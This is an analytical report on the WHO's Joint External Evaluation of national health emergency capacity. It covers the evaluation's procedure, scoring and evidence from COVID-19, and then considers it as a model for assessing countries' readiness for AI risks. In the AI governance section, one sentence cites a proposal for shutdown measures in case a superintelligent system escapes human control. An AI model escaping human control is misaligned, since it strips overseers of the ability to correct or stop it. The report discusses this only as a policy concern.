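# The WHO's Joint External Evaluation as a model for peer review of national AI safety capacity

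## How a Joint External Evaluation works

A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary review of how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies, including epidemics, chemical spills and deliberate attacks. The country's officials first assess the country themselves. Foreign experts then visit for about a week, and the two sides agree on scores from 1 to 5 for several dozen abilities, such as disease surveillance and laboratory testing. The World Health Organization (WHO) has run these reviews since 2016, and most countries have now had at least one.

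Little in the format is specific to disease, so it could be a model for reviewing how well governments can handle the risks of advanced AI. How far it would apply to AI depends above all on who sets the scores and what evidence they use.

### The International Health Regulations and the trouble with self-reports

The JEE grew out of the International Health Regulations (IHR), which legally bind 196 states. In 2003 the coronavirus disease SARS spread across four continents and killed 774 people, which gave new momentum to a long-planned revision of the regulations. Governments adopted the new text in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. According to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, every state must notify the WHO of health events that may spread across borders. It must also build and maintain core capacities, meaning the ability to detect, assess, report and respond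 to such events, including at airports, ports and land crossings. An amended text has applied to 182 of the 196 states since 19 September 2025.

States had until June 2012 to build the core capacities, with two possible extensions up to June 2016. For years the main check on progress was an annual self-report by each government on its capacities. *Joint External Evaluation* (2017), by Bell, Tappero and colleagues at the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other agencies behind the JEE, notes that only a third of states had reported full compliance by 2016. Most had not reported every year.

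The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 in West Africa gave reason to doubt even those reports. In March 2015, with the disease threatening to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, WHO regional offices sent missions to see how ready other countries were. In the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes much of the Middle East and Pakistan, 84% of the countries assessed had reported public-health contingency plans for their points of entry, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. Every country had reported a committee to coordinate the IHR across ministries, but the missions found one in only 25%. Bell and colleagues caution that the missions used an Ebola checklist, which served a different purpose from the self-report form. Still, whether a committee exists is a fairly simple question, so the difference between forms probably doesn't explain the gap between 100% and 25%.

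In November 2014, a WHO review committee recommended that countries move from self-evaluation alone to a mix of self-evaluation, peer review and voluntary external evaluation. Meanwhile, the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), a partnership that 26 nations and several international organisations started in February 2014, was building its own independent assessment of progress in 11 areas of health security. The CDC led the work. Six countries volunteered as pilots (Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom), and the GHSA published their results on its website, marked in red, yellow or green.

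In January 2016 the WHO, the CDC and other GHSA partners met in Cairo and merged the GHSA's assessment with the WHO's own monitoring plans. They approved the resulting JEE tool in February. Like the GHSA pilots, it used outside experts, but its scope was wider, with 19 areas that covered chemical and radiation emergencies as well as infectious disease.

### From request to action plan

A review begins when a government requests one in writing, through the WHO's representative in the country or its regional office. The government then grades itself with the same tool that the visiting team will use. WHO's *International Health Regulation (IHR) Joint External Evaluation (JEE) Country Implementation Guide* (2017) allows three months or more for this stage, because it involves officials responsible for agriculture, animal health, border control, chemical safety and security as well as the health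 ministry. They collect the laws, plans and earlier assessments that support their answers, and the file must reach the visiting team at least a week before the mission. Bell and colleagues point out that without documents the visitors may struggle to recognise capacities that a country has.

The WHO puts together the team. By 2017 it had a roster of about 400 experts from governments, international organisations and universities. A typical team had eight to 12 members, chosen for a mix of professions, regions and experience. According to CDC's *Joint External Evaluations (JEE)* page, US experts sat on more than 75% of the teams for the 67 reviews completed by the end of 2017. After the first ten reviews, the organisers concluded that much depended on a strong team leader, and the WHO began to train people for the job.

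Teams can be larger than that. The one that went to Nepal in late 2022 had 23 members, including a professional writer (WHO, *Joint external evaluation of IHR core capacities of Nepal*, 2023). Eight worked for the WHO. Others came from the health ministries of Morocco, Sri Lanka and Thailand, Germany's public health institute, and the World Bank. The leader came from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

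The visit normally takes five days, one for site visits and four for discussion. In Nepal, the visitors spent Monday at sites including the national public health laboratory, a hospital, the international airport and the zoo. For each of the 19 areas, the host's specialists present their self-assessment, then discuss strengths, gaps and the right score with the visitors. The two groups aim for full agreement. If they cannot reach it, the team leader decides, and the final report sets out each side's position.

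The procedure is deliberately looser than an inspection. The WHO tells host countries that the process is "not an audit or an inspection" and assumes that a country which volunteered wants a valid result. Countries must support every answer with documents, but the Nepal report states that the team would not independently verify what the government told it. Avoiding inflated scores therefore depends heavily on the host's candour, and on the judgement of experts who have read the file, asked questions for four days and visited a handful of buildings.

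The two sides also pick three to five priority actions for each area. On the last day, the team presents its preliminary results to ministers or other senior officials. A summary with the scores is supposed to appear right after the mission, and the host usually gets a draft of the full report within two weeks. The WHO publishes the full report only after the host approves it, which can take a while. In Nepal, the team left Kathmandu on 2 December 2022, and the WHO published the report on 24 May 2023.

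The government is then expected to turn the findings into a national action plan for health security. WHO's *A 3 step strategic framework for NAPHS* (2018) describes the main tasks: choosing which areas and activities come first, working out the cost, and matching it to available money. Donors can use the published scores to see where the gaps are, though nothing obliges anyone to pay for filling them. Nepal's plan dates from 2025, more than two years after the visit. The WHO recommends a new JEE every four to five years. Pakistan, one of the first countries to have a review, had its first in 2016 and its second in 2023.

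### What the scores mean

The current edition is the third, WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), revised after COVID-19. It has 56 indicators, up from 49 in the second edition, grouped into 19 technical areas. Eight areas concern prevention (including laws, financing, food safety and immunisation), three concern detection, and five concern response. The remaining three are points of entry, chemical events and radiation emergencies.

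Each indicator has five levels, with the same names and general meanings for every indicator. Each indicator also has its own description of each level, which evaluators use to choose the level. The table shows the general meanings and the specific descriptions for indicator D2.1, which covers early warning surveillance, the system meant to detect an outbreak in its first days.

| Level | General meaning | What D2.1 demands |
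|---|---|---|
| 1. No capacity | The elements of the capacity are missing | The country has no national surveillance strategy, guidelines or procedures, or is still writing them |
| 2. Limited capacity | Work has begun and some elements exist | The documents exist but are not in use; surveillance works, but without systematic immediate or weekly reporting |
| 3. Developed capacity | The elements exist, but their future is not secure | The documents are in use at national level; immediate and weekly reports include laboratory results |
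| 4. Demonstrated capacity | The elements exist and have secure funding for a few years | The documents are also in use at the level below the national one; routine case counts and reports of unusual events feed into each other |
| 5. Sustainable capacity | Everything works and will last, and the country helps others | One national system covers all hazards and sectors down to local level; the country regularly tests, reviews and updates it |

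A country gets a level only if it meets every requirement of that level and the levels below it, so a single missing element can hold the score down. The specific requirements for an indicator do not exactly match the general definitions of the levels. Under the general definitions, moving from 3 to 4 depends on secure funding, while for D2.1 it depends on reach and integration. A 4 on D2.1 therefore does not guarantee that the surveillance system has a budget for next year.

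Nepal received a 3. The WHO report credits it with a network of hospitals that send data to an early warning system, and with a weekly public bulletin based on those data. But the data often arrived late or incomplete, and nobody had a process for checking their quality. Nepal was also still setting up event-based surveillance, which means watching for signals such as news stories or calls to a hotline instead of waiting for hospitals to count diagnosed cases. That gap alone would have ruled out level 4, which requires the two kinds of surveillance to be integrated. Even the 3 seems to have involved some judgement, because it requires reports that include laboratory results, yet the same chapter names laboratory systems among the surveillance systems that Nepal had not integrated.

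The recommendations follow from these gaps, but they cover all three surveillance indicators, not just D2.1. The team's main recommendation was to develop, test and strengthen a "National Alert and Response Framework" that would combine event-based surveillance with the existing case counts. It also recommended a plan for assessing risks and responding to outbreaks, with a deadline of 2025, as well as a shared platform for health data and a lasting training programme.

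Across all 56 indicators, Nepal received 12 scores of 1, 23 of 2, 14 of 3, seven of 4 and none of 5. Immunisation scored highest, with a 4 on each of its three indicators, while every indicator for biosafety and radiation emergencies scored 1. These scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier editions because the third edition has stricter requirements for the same score, so a country that drops from 3 to 2 between two reviews may not have lost any capacity.

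### Other ways to judge preparedness

The JEE is one of four parts of the WHO's monitoring framework for the IHR, and the annual self-report is still the only compulsory part. A JEE can serve as a check on the self-report, but their scores are hard to compare directly. On the WHO's page for Nepal, the self-report for 2024 averages 49% and the 2022 JEE averages 39%. This gap is not clear evidence that Nepal overrates itself, because the two assessments are two years apart and cover different lists of capacities. Some of the gap may also come from how the WHO calculates the JEE average, since a plain average of the 56 scores in the mission report is 46% of the maximum.

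The other two parts are simulation exercises and after-action reviews. Officials respond to an invented emergency in an exercise and go back over a real one in an after-action review. Both examine how people and systems perform under pressure, whereas a JEE mostly records the capacity a country has in place beforehand. The two overlap somewhat, because the top level of many JEE indicators requires a country to have exercised its system. But a country can have the plan, the laboratory and the trained staff that earn a 4 and still respond badly.

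People often confuse the JEE with the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which is outside the WHO's framework. The index uses many of the same standards, but its researchers score countries from public documents, without a visit or the country's consent. The GHS Index's page on the JEE, *The World Health Organization (WHO) Joint External Evaluation (JEE) Tool*, describes the index as "an involuntary, independent assessment" that gives extra weight to government transparency and to background conditions in the country. The index can therefore cover governments that would never invite a team, but its researchers cannot see unpublished plans or ask officials whether published ones are in use.

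### Who has taken part and how they scored

Countries had completed 52 reviews by July 2017, and Nepal's review at the end of 2022 was the 118th. In mid-2026, WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* platform listed 193 missions, 126 countries, 105 reports and 11 reviews in preparation.

Missions outnumber countries mainly because many countries have had more than one review. The mission count also includes missions to parts of countries. WHO's list has separate entries for Zanzibar and the rest of Tanzania, and for the Yemeni cities of Aden and Sanaa, which rival authorities control. The number of countries is therefore the better measure of reach: 126, or about 64% of the 196 states bound by the IHR. The 126 include rich countries such as the United States, which had a review in September 2024. There are 88 fewer reports than missions, although public release is supposed to be a basic feature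 of the JEE. Some reports may still be in drafting, and some hosts may not have approved theirs.

*Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) was the earliest broad look at the results, covering the 55 countries whose scores were public by March 2018. It uses 4 as the minimum score a country should aim for, since a 4 implies a capacity that works and will last for at least a few years. The median score was below 4 on 43 of the 48 indicators then in use. Scores were lowest on antibiotic resistance, where the median for programmes to prevent overuse of antibiotics was 1, and on biosecurity. Countries did best on vaccine delivery, laboratory testing for priority diseases and surveillance based on symptoms.

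These medians cover only the 55 countries that had volunteered by then. Of these, 23 were in the WHO's Africa region, and 69% had low or lower-middle incomes, compared with 43% of all WHO members. The median fell below 4 on 46 indicators in Africa, but on only seven in the nine countries from Europe and the Americas.

More recent averages show a similar pattern. On WHO's dashboard in May 2025, immunisation had the highest average of the 19 areas, at 69% of the maximum score, followed by surveillance at 64%. Biosafety and biosecurity had the lowest, at 40%, which corresponds to a score of 2.

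Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure what they are meant to. They combined each country's results into a single index and compared it with other national statistics using rank correlation, in which 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 with life expectancy and 0.81 with national income per person. They concluded that the JEE probably measures the strength of public health systems accurately. But richer countries tend to have both longer lives and better laboratories, so a score that mostly tracked wealth would produce similar correlations. Within Africa, the correlation with income fell to 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 23 countries, and child mortality was the only one of the three health outcomes still clearly linked to the scores. None of the statistics they used measured how a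 country had coped with an epidemic.

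## Whether the scores predicted results in COVID-19

About 100 countries had been through a JEE when COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, so the pandemic tested how well the scores predicted results. JEE scores measure a country's capacity before an emergency, while infections and deaths reflect its performance during one. If the capacities in the JEE matter a lot, countries with high scores should have done better than otherwise similar countries with low scores.

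The United States averaged 82% in its 2016 JEE and Bangladesh 46%, yet the United States reported far more COVID-19 deaths per person. But Americans are older on average, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Countries also differ enormously in what share of their COVID-19 deaths they record. Researchers have dealt with these problems in different ways, which probably explains much of their disagreement about whether the scores predicted results.

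### Studies of recorded deaths

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) expected countries with higher scores to find their first case sooner and to have fewer deaths. They tested the first idea on the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February 2020, when every country's first case was still linked to travel from China. The main factor was how many infected air passengers a country was likely to receive. Countries with a higher risk found a case sooner, and this risk alone explained about 63% of the variation once the researchers left out Nepal, an outlier. JEE scores added little, though countries with higher scores did find their first case slightly sooner, a statistically significant association. The regression included only countries that had reported a case, so it didn't measure whether countries with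 higher scores caught cases that others missed.

Countries with higher JEE scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of 0.37. In a model that accounted for age, the JEE score was no longer clearly associated with deaths, while each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths.

Six months is a short time in a pandemic that reached some regions much later than others. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, followed 91 countries until March 2021. They accounted for age, access to health care, health spending and the strictness of government restrictions, among other things. Three months into the pandemic, higher scores still went with more COVID-19 deaths. At six and 12 months there was no statistically significant link. (The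 abstract gives a negative coefficient at 12 months, but the results table gives a positive one, which also fits the text.)

Jain and colleagues also compared the same JEE scores with deaths from ordinary communicable diseases in 2019. Each extra percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer deaths, even after adjustment for national income. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast in 96 countries. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, but had no significant link to COVID-19 deaths up to July 2021. Lee and colleagues adjusted only for age and urbanisation, so their influenza result could partly reflect wealth.

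One explanation is that the JEE suits familiar diseases better than new ones. Jain and colleagues point out that for a disease like measles, countries already have tests, vaccines and surveillance. For COVID-19 they had to build or expand most of this within weeks, and much depended on whether people kept their distance and wore masks. But the contrast may come partly from the data. The 2019 figures are estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which tries to correct for missing records, while the COVID-19 figures are deaths that countries reported.

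### Preparedness and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by using estimates of all infections and deaths, including unreported ones. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models health statistics, and covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021.

The researchers looked at infections per person and at the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. They first estimated what each country's figures would have been if its background conditions had matched the world average. These conditions included season, altitude, population density and income for infections, and age, body weight and smoking for fatality. They then compared the adjusted figures with 28 other national characteristics, including JEE and GHS Index scores.

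Neither index was meaningfully associated with infection or fatality rates, and neither were their components for prevention, detection and response. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on both indices but had low adjusted rates of infection and fatality.

Trust was a better predictor, at least of infections. Countries had fewer infections where more people said in surveys that most people can be trusted, and where more people had confidence in the government. If these links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Neither kind of trust was clearly linked to the infection-fatality ratio.

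Trust plausibly helps, since people may be more willing to follow distancing rules if they believe the government's advice and expect their neighbours to follow it too. Bollyky and colleagues also found higher vaccination rates in more trusting countries, among those rich enough to have had a good supply of vaccines. However, trust in other people is closely correlated with low inequality and low corruption, and the study tested each characteristic separately, so it doesn't show how much of the 40% is due to trust. It is also unclear how a government would raise trust to Danish levels before the next pandemic.

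### Whether prepared countries counted more of their dead

The strongest reply to the negative findings is that countries differ in data completeness, the share of actual infections or deaths they record. A country with good laboratories and surveillance will find more of its COVID-19 deaths, which makes its published figures look worse.

In a hypothetical example, two countries have the same age structure. The first is well prepared. It has 100 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and records 75% of them, so its published rate is 75. The second has 150 deaths per 100,000 but records only 9% of them, so its published rate is 13.5. The first country's published rate is more than five times the second's, although its true rate is a third lower.

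Those percentages are close to real estimates. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that 74.6% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries had been recorded by the end of 2021, compared with 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. They calculated completeness by dividing each country's reported deaths by IHME's estimate of its total. After adjusting for income, they found that a JEE score 10% higher was associated with death records that were 16% more complete and infection records that were 19% more complete.

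They then tested whether better-prepared countries had lower death rates, measured in three ways. The table shows the ratio by which the death rate changes when a country's score is 10% higher, adjusted for income. A ratio of 1.09 means the death rate is 9% higher, and 0.90 means it is 10% lower.

| Index and time since the outbreak began in each country | Reported deaths | Estimated total deaths | Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age |
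|---|---|---|---|
| GHS Index, 100 days | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| GHS Index, 300 days | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| JEE, 100 days | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| JEE, 300 days | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

After adjustments for age and missing records, which matter about equally, the GHS Index's prediction at 300 days changes from slightly more deaths to no difference, and then to 10% fewer. (The paper's text gives the first two ratios as 1.03 and 0.93, but its table lists those values for 100 days.) The final result is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.00. The JEE result at 100 days is clearer, with the ratio falling from 1.01 to 0.87 and then to 0.81, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.95. The JEE's detection score, which covers areas such as laboratories and surveillance, had the strongest link, with a ratio of 0.73 at 300 days.

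Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible conclusion using different methods in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. In simple correlations across 85 countries, high GHS Index scores went with more severe COVID-19. With methods that can handle many overlapping variables, age became by far the most important factor and the apparent harm from preparedness almost vanished. Countries with higher scores also had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) that official COVID-19 counts left unexplained, as one would expect if they were better at identifying COVID-19 deaths.

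Poorer countries almost certainly missed more deaths, but it is less certain that preparedness itself reduced deaths. Ledesma and colleagues' adjustment replaces reported deaths with IHME's modelled ones, and where data are sparse, the model predicts deaths from other national characteristics. If some of those characteristics are closely related to preparedness, the model could build in part of the link that the study then finds. When the researchers measured under-recording of deaths with excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead of IHME's, neither index's overall score was significantly linked to under-recording. They acknowledge that the choice of source changed some results and call for more direct measurement.

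One of the study's seven authors works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that created the GHS Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That is a reason to look closely at the method, but the basic point about missing deaths doesn't depend on who makes it. Jain and colleagues also warned that under-reporting could have biased their results.

### Why the adjusted studies disagree

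Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for under-reporting, using estimates from the same institute, so missing data alone cannot explain why they found no benefit from preparedness.

The two studies cover different periods. Ledesma and colleagues stopped at 300 days, before vaccines were widespread, and found a stronger link at 100 days than at 300. If the benefit of preparedness fades as a pandemic goes on, it could be hard to detect by September 2021. The studies also measured deaths differently. Bollyky and colleagues did not test deaths per person directly, and their infection-fatality ratio does not reflect deaths a country avoided by preventing infections. But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies looked at infections, and only Ledesma and colleagues found fewer of them in better-prepared countries.

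The statistical methods probably matter too. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for income in their analysis of infections, so some of the link they found may be due to conditions such as climate or altitude. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more, but they removed the effects of income and other conditions first and only then added the preparedness scores. Because rich countries tend to have higher scores, the first step can also remove some of the effect of preparedness, which biases the second step towards finding no link.

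They also set a stricter threshold for statistical significance (0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05) because they were testing 28 characteristics at once. Judging by the confidence intervals, none of the four age-adjusted results in the table above would meet it, but the link between JEE scores and fewer infections at 100 days would.

One study complicates the timing explanation because it found that the benefit of higher scores grew with time, whereas Ledesma and colleagues found that it shrank. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared GHS Index scores with reported death rates in 20 European countries, where records are fairly good and populations have similar ages. In July 2020, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of that year there was no correlation, and by the end of 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.71). Bulgaria,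 Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in mid-2020 and some of the highest a year later.

Europe's results may reflect where the virus struck first more than when preparedness helps. Preparedness is also hard to distinguish from wealth, a problem that no correction for missing deaths can solve. In mid-2021, income per person predicted excess deaths in these countries slightly better than the GHS Index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69 respectively. Gupta and colleagues' earlier comparison of JEE scores with life expectancy had the same problem.

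The evidence gives little reason to believe that preparedness made COVID-19 worse. Preparedness may have helped moderately, especially in the first months, or hardly at all. In 2019, JEE scores would not have helped a government much in predicting which countries would cope best.

### Whether prediction is a fair test

Defenders of the JEE can say that it was never meant to predict anything. Bollyky and colleagues themselves say that the reviews exist to find gaps and inform national action plans, and that their designers did not intend the scores for comparing countries. Haider and colleagues agree, but note that politicians compare their countries with neighbours and rivals anyway.

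The overall scores in these studies are also crude. Haider and colleagues used the ReadyScore, which outside researchers calculate by averaging JEE results across the 19 technical areas. It gives food safety and radiation emergencies the same weight as surveillance. Even perfectly accurate JEE scores might predict COVID-19 deaths poorly when averaged this way.

This defence is a good argument against ranking countries by their JEE scores, but filling the gaps an evaluation finds is supposed to make a country safer. If it does, countries with fewer gaps should do better on average, other things being equal. Jain and colleagues make much the same argument. A fairer test would follow the same countries over time to see whether those that raised their scores then handled outbreaks better, but none of these studies does that.

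Jain and colleagues also criticize the JEE more specifically for focusing on whether policies, procedures and systems exist, and paying less attention to their quality or to whether they can work at the speed and scale of a pandemic. For example, scientists had a COVID-19 test within two weeks of the publication of the virus's genome, but countries then had to produce and process tests in huge numbers. In April 2020 the United States had done close to 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had done nearly 7,000. A JEE could establish that a country's laboratories were able to test for priority diseases without showing how many tests they could run in a week.

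Some of what mattered was outside the health system. Public health agencies make most of the decisions in ordinary outbreaks, but in COVID-19 presidents and prime ministers decided when to close schools and borders, often with poor information and under intense public pressure. Goldschmidt argues that a score could predict pandemic results only if it could also forecast what governments would choose to do, and considers such forecasting hopeless. A review could perhaps examine how leaders get scientific advice and who has the authority to act on it, but it could hardly score the judgement of a leader who may not yet be in office.

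### What changed in the 2022 edition

In 2020, two WHO advisory committees called for changes to the organization's monitoring tools, including the JEE, in light of the pandemic. After a consultation in March 2021, a working group of experts from the WHO, its partners and member states revised the JEE.

Several of the new indicators in the third edition deal with problems that COVID-19 had exposed. The additions WHO lists include the ability to bring in extra health workers during an emergency, mass vaccination against epidemics, and research and development. Countries also get scores for assessing their readiness for emergencies and for basing travel restrictions on risk. Health services became a separate area, with an indicator for keeping essential care going during a crisis. In various areas, evaluators now ask about support for vulnerable groups, and a separate indicator covers gender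 equality in emergencies.

The indicators on extra staff and mass vaccination partly address the complaint about scale. The revision did less about trust and leadership. Community engagement remains an indicator, but none of the 56 indicators measures how much people trust their government or one another, or how well political leaders make decisions in a crisis.

It will be hard to tell whether scores from the third edition predict results any better. Thailand was the first country to use that edition, in 2022, more than two years after the pandemic began.

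## How countries' readiness for AI risks is assessed now, and what has been proposed

No one seems to have published a proposal to apply the JEE to AI safety, but several writers want to copy other parts of the IHR, mainly the duty to report dangerous events and the WHO's power to declare an international emergency. Researchers have also started to grade countries on how well their laws, institutions and procedures prepare them for the risks of advanced AI. They mostly work from public documents, as the GHS Index does in health.

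### What AI proposals take from the IHR

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on the widest range of precedents. The conference is an international organisation founded in 2022 and based in Beijing. Its report compares how the world governs nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping, then matches parts of each system to a proposed framework for AI under the United Nations.

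The IHR serve as a precedent for reporting and for emergency response. Companies and research institutions would have to assess the risks of their systems in a standard way and share the results, much as states report outbreaks. The emergency response would be based on the IHR Emergency Committee, a group of experts who advise the head of the WHO on whether to declare a global health emergency. The AI version would let countries jointly suspend risky experiments, stop a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. These powers go well beyond those of an Emergency Committee, which only gives advice, and governments don't have to follow the recommendations that result.

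The report cites reviews of countries in other fields, namely the peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which states question one another about their safety reports, and the World Trade Organization's regular reviews of its members' trade policies. It also calls for regular public evaluations of whether countries keep their commitments on AI. This is the nearest thing to a proposal for a JEE for AI, but the report mentions the nuclear peer review only in a list of precedents and doesn't design an AI equivalent.

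*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which the legal scholar Jon Truby published in TIME in late 2025, proposes a plan for emergencies only. Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. This includes events where officials only suspect that AI is involved, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Like the IHR, the plan would settle in advance what triggers an international alert and who coordinates the response. It would also include a severity scale, fast exchange of incident reports, and crisis messages by radio in case people can no longer trust what they see online.

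Truby wants the United Nations to oversee all this, using existing laws and institutions. Each government would name a contact point available at all hours, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and take part in joint exercises. These steps resemble a short list of core capacities, though Truby doesn't suggest that anyone check whether countries have them. An introductory note to Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) objects that the article treats panic as the real danger, when some breakdowns may be hard or impossible to fix.

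Other proposals also plan for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly when one occurs. It would also give a formal role in crisis response to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. A second TIME article by Truby, summarised by the Centre for International Law at NUS in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, calls for agreed warning signs and shutdown measures in case a superintelligent system escapes human control. None of these plans includes a detailed method for measuring the national capacities it would depend on.

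### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) tries to measure countries' readiness for AI risks. It grades 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). It leaves out military AI. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, as they had the year before. The writing group came from Chinese universities, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the conference itself.

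The researchers began with 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. They looked for answers in laws, official announcements, membership lists and other primary sources. Laws and institutions counted if they were in place on 31 August 2026, while actions such as investigations and exercises had to date from 2024 or later. General cybersecurity and data-protection rules did not count, and the researchers did not treat the passing of a rule as proof that it had been carried out.

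The questions feed into 22 indicators, grouped in six dimensions. For each indicator, a country gets one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The assessor checks the conditions for S first, then works down until the country meets all the conditions for a tier. The tier depends on which questions get a yes, not how many.

For incident reporting, tier A requires an official channel for reports of AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. Tier S also requires formal arrangements for sharing the information, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database. A reporting channel alone is enough for tier B.

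The researchers treat the S and A tiers as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how common these tiers were in each dimension, and on which indicators the most and the fewest of the 24 countries reached them.

| Dimension | Share of grades in S or A | Most countries in S or A | Fewest countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Government's own resources and follow-through (7) |
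| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Monitoring of risk signals (16) | Registration and auditing of AI systems (6) |
| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Participation in international bodies (14) | Cross-border information exchange and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
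| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries did best on laws, coordinating bodies and standards, and worse on practical work such as handling incident reports, controlling how companies deploy AI, and holding exercises with other countries. About 40% had stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them.

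Only a quarter of the countries reached S or A on incident reporting, but the criteria may make the gap look larger than it is. A country with a reporting law and a working channel still gets a B if its officials have published nothing about handling an incident, whether because they kept the details confidential or because nobody has reported one yet.

High-income countries had much better grades overall than the other two income groups, which were similar to each other. One of those groups had only three countries, so its grades are weak evidence about poorer countries in general. As with JEE scores, the link with income would make it hard to test whether the grades predict results.

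A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Governments differ in how much they publish and how easy their websites are to use, so a secretive government with a good emergency plan could get a lower grade than an open one with a mediocre plan.

The researchers warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement or ranking of any country's capacity. They do not calculate overall scores, and their chart lists countries alphabetically within income groups. Outsiders could still turn the tiers into numbers and average them, as they have with JEE scores.

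### Other assessments of countries

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai ranks 40 economies, giving equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The 2026 edition put the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The index covers much more than safety. For example, countries get credit for supplying models that anyone can download and for helping poorer countries build digital infrastructure. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a country could cope with an AI emergency.

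The Global Index for AI Safety is closer to the subject and also covers 40 countries. Zeng's research group compiles it and scores the countries. The World Internet Conference cites the index's 2025 finding that only six of the 40 had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. Researchers can easily check signatures without visiting a country, but signatures are weak evidence of what a government could do in an emergency.

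UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a Readiness Assessment Methodology that involves the country much more than the two indices do. Experts in the country, usually working for UNESCO, answer a long questionnaire with help from the government and other local groups. The result is a national report with recommendations. This makes the process more like a JEE, but no team of foreign peers visits to agree scores with officials. The method accompanies UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it covers law, education, culture and the economy, and deals only partly with the severe risks of advanced models.

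### One indicator, from a desk and on a visit

The World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment has an indicator for exchanging risk information and holding exercises with other countries. Two of its four questions are whether the national computer emergency team belongs to an international or regional network of such teams, and whether the country has signed an arrangement with another country to share risk information that explicitly covers AI. The other two are whether, since 2024, the country has issued a warning or guidance on AI safety or security jointly with a foreign institution, and whether it has taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario in that time.

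| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | The sharing arrangement, a joint warning or guidance, and an exercise |
| A | An exercise, plus either the sharing arrangement or a joint warning or guidance |
| B | At least one of the three |
| C | Membership of a network of emergency teams |
| D | None of the above |

Suppose an assessor is grading an invented country. The country's emergency team is listed as a member of FIRST, a global association of such teams, so the first answer is yes. The government has signed a cybersecurity agreement with a neighbour, but the agreement doesn't mention AI, so the second is no. The country's cybersecurity agency signed 2025 international guidance on securing AI systems, so the third is yes. A report lists the country among the participants in a regional exercise that practised responding to an attack by AI agents, so the fourth is also yes, and the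 country's grade is A.

If the organisers had not published that list, the same country would have received a B. No country can receive an A without an exercise. Seven of the 24 countries received an A.

No visiting team currently checks any of this for AI, so the rest of the example is hypothetical. A team modelled on the JEE would start with the same documents, then talk to the people who do the work. It could ask who took part in the exercise, what went wrong and whether anyone fixed it. It might learn that the computer emergency team attended without telling the country's AI safety institute, which a list of participants would not show. That would be a serious gap if the two had to work together in a real incident.

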